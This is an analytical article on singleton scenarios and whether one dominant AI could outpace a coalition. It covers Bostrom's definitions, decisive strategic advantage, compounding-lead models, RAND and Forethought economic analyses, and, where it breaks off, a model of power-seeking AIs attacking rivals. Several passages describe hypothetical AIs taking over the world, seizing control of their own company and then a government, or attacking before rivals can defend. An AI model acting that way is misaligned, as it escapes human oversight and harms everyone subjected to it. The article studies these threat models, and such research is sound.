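# One dominant AI against a coalition of weaker agents: singleton scenarios and whether they would hold

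## What is a singleton, and what would one dominant AI be?

In the study of the long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) set out the standard version of the idea in *What is a Singleton?*, based on informal remarks he had published in 2002. The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. Much of the interest in singletons comes from artificial intelligence, because an AI far stronger than every rival might become one, acting either for itself or for its owner.

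A singleton is usually contrasted with a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several agents hold power and none can subdue the rest. Which one comes about depends on a contest between a leader and its followers. The leader is the most capable AI, or that AI and its owner if they act as one. The followers are the less capable agents, whether other AIs, companies, states or people. Followers that pool their strength against the leader form a coalition.

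### The definition and its examples

According to Bostrom, the agency at the top of a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Being the strongest power is therefore not enough to be a singleton. The United States, for example, has the largest military budget in the world but cannot stop Russia from aiming nuclear missiles at it.

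A singleton's domain must include everyone close enough to interfere with it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were that close. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

The definition doesn't specify what kind of thing the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, if the machine were powerful enough that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, which goes on to dominate the world.

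In Bostrom's strangest example, nobody is in charge. Suppose a moral code requires people to give preferential treatment to others who keep it. Once enough people keep the code and can check who else does, holdouts are better off joining, so it spreads until everyone keeps it. If the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, because the shared values and the people who hold them together make up an "agency" in his broad sense.

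A singleton could contain many kinds of people and institutions pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do nothing but guarantee security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. The term doesn't imply a good outcome, however. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a short community encyclopedia entry, points out that a singleton might obliterate the civilisation it took over.

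### When a coalition is a singleton

According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. In a later article on openness in AI development, Bostrom (2017) all but defines a singleton as a regime in which the major global coordination or bargaining problems are solved. He then distinguishes the formation of a singleton from a small group capturing the future, which people tend to treat as the same event. A person can consistently fear capture by a small group and hope for a singleton, since a singleton could carry out many people's wishes as easily as a few people's.

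A coalition that coordinates well enough would itself be a singleton. Suppose the followers band together, stop the leader, and then keep a shared way of making decisions, with enforcement strong enough that no member can defy them. The world would then have a single agency at the top, even though that agency has many members. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described something similar in his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote that if no machine can improve itself fast enough to take over, uploaded human minds might set up a "constitutional operating system", with majority vote controlling the account that has ultimate authority over it.

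Most alliances fall well short of being a singleton. An alliance that forms to stop a single AI project and then dissolves leaves its members as free to threaten each other as before. One whose members keep their own armies and a right of veto cannot prevent internal threats. So whether a dominant AI or a coalition wins is a separate question from whether a singleton forms. A winning coalition might become the singleton, or it might break up and leave a multipolar world.

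In the AI literature, "singleton" often has a narrower meaning than Bostrom's. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, reserves "singleton scenario" for a single superintelligence that gets decisively ahead. He also divides the alternatives more finely than most. In his multipolar scenario, a singleton remains technically possible but treaties or interactions among the agents prevent it, so a shift in power could still bring one about. In his ecosystem scenario, machine capability levels off before any agent can become dominant, and many interdependent AIs coexist and are about as hard to switch off as the internet. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes for lasting rivalry, because in the multipolar scenario the rivalry lasts only as long as politics keeps preventing dominance.

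### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not".

He gives several reasons to expect a singleton. Human societies have tended to organise at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and lately to regional alliances and international bodies. He extrapolates this trend to a singleton. Some expected technologies, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI, would make central control easier. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. A singleton might also gain voluntary support if the problems that only a singleton can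 solve became more pressing, or if a catastrophe drew attention to them. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

According to the same note, however, widespread cryptography could hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, and "enlightened resistance" might prevent a singleton if the drawbacks of creating one outweigh the benefits.

The historical trend is the weakest of these grounds. None of the international bodies at the end of Bostrom's trend can stop its strongest members from defying it, so the step from such bodies to a singleton has no precedent. The number of sovereign states also rose during the twentieth century, as empires broke up. The argument from technology is stronger, although it depends on which technologies arrive and who has them. The hypothesis is only that a singleton will form eventually, which allows for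 centuries of rivalry first and need not involve an AI. A person can therefore accept it and still think it unlikely that one AI will come to dominate in the next few decades. The hypothesis does rely on the possibility that a singleton might be permanent, because then one has to form only once.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI or its owner with this advantage could create a singleton. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) asks separately whether some project will get such an advantage and whether it will then use it to create a singleton.

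Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on its opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be nowhere near sufficient today. Dominating civilisation is also harder than destroying it. An AI that could wreck civilisation but would perish in the attempt is extremely dangerous, yet it has no decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that there may be no level of AI capability at which a one-level lead confers dominance; the leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15.

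Bostrom's wording does not settle how certain victory must be. Takahashi's stricter version requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Under that version, a leader that could disarm every state except for one submarine it cannot find would not yet have the advantage. Under a looser reading, it might have the advantage if its chances of winning were good enough and it was willing to lose a few cities.

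A leader with the advantage becomes a singleton only if it decides to use that advantage and succeeds. Bostrom's test case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union developed its own bomb in 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of the relevant chapter, describes the options the United States had. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened a first strike, or carried one out, to destroy the Soviet capacity to make a bomb. Bertrand Russell at times favoured preventive war, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. The United States could also have used its monopoly to found a world authority. The Baruch plan of 1946 was a partial step towards this. An international agency would have taken over nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin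 saw that the American side could outvote him, and the plan collapsed.

Bostrom thinks an AI in the same position would be more willing to act. Human leaders will rarely stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI's goals might make that gamble worth taking. An AI that is one coherent agent also wouldn't have to worry, as a human faction bent on conquest does, about splitting or about an inner group turning on the rest. And a superintelligence might be able to disarm other countries without killing anyone, whereas bombing Soviet cities would have been an atrocity.

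These arguments are plausible, but the nuclear case supports them less than it seems to. A commenter in Grace's reading group objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large piece of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If so, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, and its restraint is weak evidence of what the holder of one would do. The point about coherence assumes that the AI is one agent.

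Policy writers sometimes quickly assume that whoever gains the advantage would use it successfully. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the expectation that whoever first builds superintelligence could forcibly stop all other AI programmes, by threats or military action. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies a gap in a well-known version of that view, held by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to win the race. He seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war while America was building superintelligence, and that America could afterwards intimidate Beijing or disarm and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. These are separate conditions, and if either fails, the leader does not become a singleton, however impressive its technology.

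### Whose advantage would it be?

"One dominant AI" can mean at least three things, and arguments that hold for one of them often fail for another.

If an AI acts on its own goals, the AI alone is the leader, and the company that built it is among the followers, possibly without knowing it. Yudkowsky had this case in mind when he argued that a hostile AI with a decisive lead would gain 10 units of value from sharing technology and trading, but 1,000 from taking over. The figures are invented, and the conclusion that the AI would take over depends on its being able to do so easily.

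An AI might instead obey a company or a state. The leader would then be the AI and its owner together, and humans would decide whether to dominate, subject to the fears, scruples and internal quarrels that restrain human governments. Grace's notes warn that the group that controls a project can differ greatly in size from the group that works on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside America. Obedience does not make domination less likely. Carl Shulman, whom Hanson quotes in the 2008 debate, argued that if people could control a workforce of uploaded minds well enough to keep their own wealth safe, a state could control one well enough to create a global singleton.

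In the remaining case, many copies of one AI act as a single agent. Being copies does not guarantee that they will. Grace points out that all the instances of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without the AI having a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society would be using the instances for different purposes. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. A model that runs in every bank and ministry in the world dominates the market but may have no power of its own.

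To become one agent, the copies would need a common goal and some way of acting on it together. In a 2017 article, Bostrom warns that AIs built from one template might all contain the same control flaw. Copies that fail in the same way might end up with the same goal, but they would still need to coordinate. Takahashi adds a physical limit. Signals travel no faster than light, and results in computer science show that when links between parts of a distributed system fail, the system cannot in general guarantee both that all its parts hold the same information and that they always respond promptly. Distant copies must therefore sometimes wait for each other or act on different information. He concedes that the difficulty largely disappears when the system has time to wait, so it matters mainly in fast-moving conflicts.

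### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one. The passage reprinted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* predicts an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. It compares the machine with people and does not discuss rival machines.

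Bostrom's 2005 note cites K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the 1980s book that popularised molecular nanotechnology, for the idea that one agency could turn a breakthrough into a decisive lead. Bostrom's contribution was to define the result, a singleton, abstractly enough to cover a machine, a tyrant or a world parliament.

The 2008 debate applied the idea of a singleton to AI. Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local entity the option of becoming a singleton, and stressed that the entity might not take it. He distinguished three landscapes. In a smooth one, nobody gets this option even if everyone keeps their discoveries secret. In a steeper one, the leader pulls away if the parties keep their discoveries secret, but not if they share them. In one with cliffs, a single further discovery gives somebody the option however much the parties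 have shared. He put nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third.

Hanson replied that people can cause a fight to the finish just by expecting one. Any big new technology looks like a war to people who believe their rivals see it as one, so anyone who claims AI is special needs an argument that does not depend on this effect. He granted that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if the rest of Yudkowsky's picture were right. But he did not believe AI would advance as fast as Yudkowsky expected. As Hanson understood him, Yudkowsky's AI would go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in under a week, too fast for other teams to catch up or respond. The two debated again, live, in June 2011 and still disagreed, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

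*Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership, and the vocabulary has since spread to military studies. Zweibelson (2023), in an American Marine Corps journal, describes a "singleton paradox" in which an AI singleton might either end war or start one between those who have a singleton and those trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition, the second possibility is a war over whether there will be a singleton, because an agency that others can still seriously challenge is not yet a singleton.

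The most direct objection to the book came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and because it gains more by selling its invention than by hoarding it. Even in wartime, he expected coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions were left. Anyone who predicts a single winner therefore has to explain why AI would be different. Christiano thought the main possible reason was an abrupt jump in productivity, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

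## How could a small lead become dominance, and is any AI pulling away now?

A lead can become large without an abrupt jump in productivity. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, whoever has the best systems makes the fastest progress. A head start of a few months might then grow into a gap that nobody else can close. Whether it does depends mainly on how fast AI improves compared with how long followers take to catch up.

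### Recursive self-improvement and the lag

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Good imagined a machine that designs its successor unaided, but the process could begin earlier, inside an AI company, while people still do some of the research. The company's models would suggest changes to the training method, write the code and run the experiments. The next model would do the same work better or faster. As models do more of the research, its pace would depend more on how capable they are.

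How much a lag matters depends on the speed of growth. Suppose that a single number measures strength, that it doubles every D months for everyone, and that a follower's lag is L months. The follower now stands where the leader stood L months ago, and the leader has doubled its strength L/D times since then. The leader is therefore

2^(L/D)

times as strong as the follower. If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the leader is twice as strong. If the doubling time is one month and the lag is still four, the leader is 16 times as strong.

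Under these assumptions the ratio stays constant. A leader that is twice as strong today will still be twice as strong in ten years, though both sides will have grown. A small lead becomes dominance only if L/D rises, which happens when growth speeds up and the lag doesn't shrink in proportion.

Whether growth speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to capability. If a unit of effort always adds the same amount of capability, capability grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to itself. If discoveries become harder to find, the growth rate might be proportional only to the square root of capability, so that capability rises with the square of the time since the start. A follower that started six months late would then have a quarter of the leader's capability at the end of the leader's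 first year and 81% after five years. The leader's relative lead shrinks even though the lag is still six months. If each discovery makes the next ones easier, the growth rate might be proportional to the square of capability. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it widens the lead.

### When growth itself accelerates

On a hyperbolic curve each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Let x be the number of months left before the leader gets there. The leader's strength is proportional to 1/x. The follower is on the same curve L months behind, so its strength is proportional to 1/(x + L), and the leader is

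(x + L)/x

times as strong. With a lag of six months, the ratio is 1.25 when the leader has 24 months left, 1.5 at 12 months, 2 at six months and 4 at two months. At that last point the leader equals four such followers together, if their strengths simply add up.

The lag stays at six months throughout, but the leader grows more in each six-month period. Its next doubling takes a year when 24 months are left and one month when two months are left. For most of the race the leader therefore looks only slightly ahead, and its advantage exceeds four to one only in the last two months. Whether that is long enough to do anything decisive depends on how fast the leader can attack and how fast the others can defend.

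These illustrative numbers show that a constant lag can become overwhelming without any sudden breakthrough. But no real quantity becomes infinite, so the curve has to bend somewhere, and the outcome depends on where. If the leader reached a ceiling six months before the curve would become infinite, it would never be more than twice as strong as the follower, which would catch up six months later. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The lag shrinks if the follower can copy the leader, and grows if the leader can buy up the chips that everyone needs. Using a single number for strength also treats research skill, factories and soldiers as the same thing.

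### Can a leader stay ahead for long enough?

In the technology races that Bostrom lists in *Superintelligence*, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest follower. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the United States launched a satellite within four months of Sputnik. A one-year lead would make an AI eight times as strong as its follower if strength doubled every four months, and about 4,000 times as strong if it doubled every month.

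Bostrom thought an AI might guard its lead better than a human organisation does. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, lists his reasons. The parts of an AI system share its goals, so there is no disloyal employee to sell its secrets. Even a rival that found out what the leader was doing would need time to change its equipment and methods. Wu replies that rivals can make the same discovery independently, since everyone starts from the same published science, and that the leader may hit a bottleneck while they catch up. The reply is sound, but independent discovery still takes time, which a follower lacks when progress is accelerating.

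Christiano objected more broadly that a small group does less research than the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's view that AI progress would be gradual and spread among many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

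He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. He compared countries across time using Elo ratings from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world in 1910. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage that a 30-year lead would have given then, and if it runs 100 times faster, about four months should be enough.

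Kokotajlo then explained how a project might get that far ahead without doing more research than everyone else combined. Every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has more to work with than any rival, even though its rivals together discover more. He didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to give away its discoveries by selling products. He noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

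In his closing scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, but by then six months of progress is like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high, because at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Much of this corrected range falls short of the 30 years his argument requires, so the scenario works only if progress has sped up further by then.

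Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 300 secret ideas and the world produces 100 a year, the project is three years ahead. If the world starts producing 1,000 a year, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the project needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead. A project that makes most of the discoveries itself can keep its lead because its stock of secret ideas grows as fast as progress does, but a project that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources can't.

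He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind, like the constant lag in the formulas above. Public knowledge acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leading car's distance ahead still increases slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot. So the more widely research is shared, the harder it is to stay far ahead, which is close to what Christiano had argued.

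The correction doesn't settle the matter, because it isn't clear which kind of lead produces power. When a commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas after all, Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that his model had been crude. He still believed that a lead of between four months and three years would be enough if someone could keep it. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a corporation. The corporation might take control of the American government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism with AI's help, perhaps after its own AI had taken control of the corporation.

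His point about spying also depends on who does the copying. Human engineers may need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, and a leader growing at 100 times the old pace would have moved on long before they finished. Copying would be faster if the engineers had AI only slightly behind the leader's, or could rent the leader's own. If several leading companies were competing, they would probably rent out their AI. A single leading company that also made the products would have a strong incentive to stop customers from using its AI to copy them.

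### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Economic growth could lead to dominance without an attack on anyone. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He does not consider whether other countries would intervene by force, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

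His main argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can, including physical work if it has robots. Today a country cannot turn its output directly into more workers. With AGI it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers, so growth would keep accelerating. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

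If growth is hyperbolic, a bigger economy is in the same position as one with a head start. Suppose two blocs don't trade, and one has 60% of world output and the other 40%. Hyperbolic growth would make the larger bloc's output infinite at a finite date. Its share would be 67% when half the time to that date had passed, 86% when 90% had passed, and 98% when 99% had passed. Its share would pass 99% before its output had doubled eight times.

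Trade complicates this. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with each other, they would form the larger bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This estimate makes sense only if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States 73% of the total. An eightfold rise in its 25% share would be 200%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

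But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines and skills from many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate them. Davidson replies that ending trade would hurt both sides. If everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would keep its share and still be on course to outgrow the others. When output doubles every year, or every few weeks, a temporary loss matters little compared with permanent superiority. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to get a better deal.

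Technological diffusion troubles him more. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Buyers of a new chip or robot can take it apart to learn how it works. American companies would also want to sell AI abroad, because AI is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are in other countries. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

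To outgrow the world, a government would have to stop many of these sales, which would make its own country poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably do it, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. A small group might seize the American government and run it with obedient AIs. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

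Members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about each other. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop a faction from breaking away. The worry is stronger than he allows if the prize is permanent, because a member that expects to be excluded next time has little reason to join.

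His other argument concerns unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system could dwarf the countries that stayed on Earth. Claiming space could make a temporary advantage permanent, though it might not create dominance by itself, because shares would stay the same if each country claimed space in proportion to its economy. A country that had reached 90% of world output through better technology would expect others to match its technology once progress stopped, but this would no longer help them if it had already taken most of the solar system.

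Davidson also asks whether a single company could do this. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before the monopoly ended. In his example, the company starts with $1 trillion of capital, the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and nine months remain. The company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, and at that pace the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world. He has since become less sceptical, because a company might greatly improve its software before building factories. He still thinks the outcome is unlikely, and it would also require a government to let one company acquire the means of making a vast army.

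### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Whether an early lead grows or shrinks depends on which is faster, the compounding of the leader's growth or the spread of technology. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, models when each process would win out. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter. This definition covers only economic superiority, not whether the leader could turn it into political or military control.

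The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in deployment and in hardware. Technology is how good a bloc's AI is. Deployment is how widely its economy uses that AI. Hardware is the chips, data centres and power that run it. The gaps are differences between logarithms, so 0 means parity and 0.5 means that the leader is about 65% ahead. Write X for the technology gap and Z for the deployment gap. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, they change as follows:

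change in X per year = λx·X + β·Z

change in Z per year = ρ·X + λz·Z

A negative λx means that the technology gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. When λx is zero, the gap stays the same, as in the exponential race with a constant lag. A positive λx means that recursive self-improvement is strong enough to widen the gap. The parameter β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use.

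| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | how the technology gap feeds on itself or fades | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | how fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | how fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | how much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
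| τ | how strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | the output of an AI worker compared with a human one | 1 to 16 |

The leader also starts with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.

A positive λx can make the gap grow without limit by itself. But the gap can also grow when λx is negative, if

βρ > λx·λz

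For the leader to pull away, the loop between using AI and improving it has to be stronger than the forces that close the two gaps. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would fade quickly on their own, at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of β and ρ is 0.81, while the product of the two fade rates is only 0.04, so the leader pulls away.

When hardware is scarce, a bloc cannot use more AI than its hardware allows, and income matters more. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. If capital moves quickly to wherever it earns most, and λx is negative, the gap grows when

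βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Scarce hardware can hold the leader back. In the example Sytsma calls a "stable gap", λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, these values would make the gap grow, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the comparison is between 0.01 and 0.015, so the gap eventually closes. But a leader that reinvests enough of its income can turn the shortage into a barrier that the follower cannot get past.

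Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about a fifth of them, the gap closed. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which few people would call dominance. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed, but it made extreme outcomes more common. When capital moved quickly, a hundredfold gap developed in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

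These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for λx is positive, so most of the runs included self-reinforcing technology from the start. Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.5 from an estimate that automated research would make software progress three to six times faster. To do so, he had to assume that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. There is no historical evidence for β and ρ. Their mid-range values multiply to 0.25, more than twice the largest value λx·λz can take when λx and λz are both negative, so an average draw favours the leader whenever hardware is plentiful.

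Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. We would expect about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs to have a negative λx, but only 82 of those reached that gap, and almost all of the 82 depended on reinvestment in scarce hardware. Extreme dominance without recursive self-improvement is therefore possible in the model, but rare.

Self-reinforcing technology also makes a late response much less effective. Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's hardware, reinvestment and learning from deployment once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version of these restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

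The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that each bloc controls its AI, and it leaves out alliances and wars, which matter in a contest for power. A follower facing a leader 50 times as rich would probably not keep trading and investing as before, so the longer trajectories show what would happen if only economic forces mattered.

### What could keep the growth from running away

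All these routes are much easier for the leader if AI research speeds itself up, but the evidence suggests this may be hard. A language model's errors fall as developers spend more on training, but each further reduction of the same size takes about twice the resources. Algorithms are estimated to have improved by a roughly steady percentage each year while the number of researchers and their funding grew quickly, which suggests diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement could then look like the square-root case, in which a head start fades, rather than the hyperbolic one. However, this evidence comes from research that people direct, and nobody has yet observed what happens when AI does all of it.

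The time it takes to train a model also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Training often takes three to six months, whereas early accounts of an intelligence explosion assumed that an AI might improve itself in hours or even seconds. They assumed this because computer chips carry out billions of operations a second, but current models produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, and each fragment takes an enormous number of operations. A leader six months ahead could train one or two new generations before the follower reached the leader's starting point. If each generation were twice as strong as the last, the leader would then be two to four times as strong as the follower. To be 16 times as strong, it would have to train four generations in those six months.

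Developers can improve an AI without training a new model by changing the software around it, such as its tools and memory, in hours or days. A future AI might also learn continuously while it works, as people do. But people have achieved little by trying to improve their thinking through better habits, and it is unclear how much an AI could improve without retraining.

Hardware is slower still. Sytsma gives 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. These delays keep the doubling time from shrinking sharply, which makes a fast runaway less likely, but they also help a leader keep an existing advantage. If the leader already owns most of the best chips, its rivals cannot match its supply in a few months, even if they know exactly how its AI works.

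These constraints make a runaway lead unlikely to develop over a weekend, but harder to rule out over a year or two. Rivals would have to trail the leader by several times as long as the leader takes to double its capability, and they would have to stay that far behind while growth accelerated.

### Is any AI pulling away now?

Public evidence suggests that no AI is pulling away now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. If strength doubled every four months, a seven-week lead would make the leader about 1.3 times as strong as its nearest follower. Epoch AI also found that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. At the same doubling rate, the best models would be about twice as strong as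 the open ones.

If a developer's lead were compounding, that developer should hold first place for longer and longer, but none has held it for long. A close race today is still weak evidence about the future. In the hyperbolic example, a leader six months ahead has an advantage of only 25% two years before the runaway and 50% one year before it. Frequent changes of leader today would also mean little if growth took off later, because the outcome would depend on who was ahead at that moment.

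The pace of progress may give an earlier warning. On the hyperbolic curve, the growth rate doubles between 24 and 12 months before the runaway, so an outside observer would expect to see a sustained acceleration of roughly twofold about a year ahead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a smaller speed-up, and Anthropic was assessing its own field with information that outsiders cannot fully check.

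The true gap between AI developers is hidden because a company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. If the public lag is four months and the leader has already been using its best model in secret for three, the real lag is seven months. If strength doubles every four months, that makes the leader's model 3.4 times as strong. Rivals may have unreleased models too, in which case the real gap could be smaller than the public one. This uncertainty grows as progress speeds up, because models improve more during the same three months of secrecy. Kokotajlo's scenario began this way, with the leading companies going quiet.

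Knowing every model's exact test scores would still not show which model was strongest. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, has a maximum score, and we cannot calculate from scores of 80% and 90% how many times as strong one model is as the other. The 2^(L/D) formula requires a ratio of strengths, so using a doubling time based on benchmark results is itself a guess.

Scores also leave out how much AI each side can run. In Sytsma's model, when hardware is plentiful and capital moves quickly, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap, so a bloc with technology twice as good but half the deployment has no economic advantage. The company with the second-best model might have ten times the chips, or a government might take over the best model when it mattered. Turning a discovery into something that can compel others also takes time. As Wu notes, physicists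 discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945.

Sytsma recommends tracking how fast deployment grows, how much of the resulting income developers spend on new hardware, and how much they learn from wider use. Published scores don't measure any of these. A developer could begin to pull away on all three while still trading first place in those scores with its rivals every seven weeks.

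## Could the leader attack before the others can defend?

A leader might not have to be many times as strong as everyone else if it could attack its nearest rivals before they were able to defend themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this possibility in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. In their Lag-Attack-Defence model, the outcome depends on how long it takes to prepare an attack, how long it takes to prepare a defence, and how far behind the follower is.

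### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AIs that seek power and can improve themselves. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is acting freely on its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. There are four durations:

- takeoff time (TT), which is the same for both AIs
- lag time (LT), from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's
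- attack time (AT), which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time (DT), which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence

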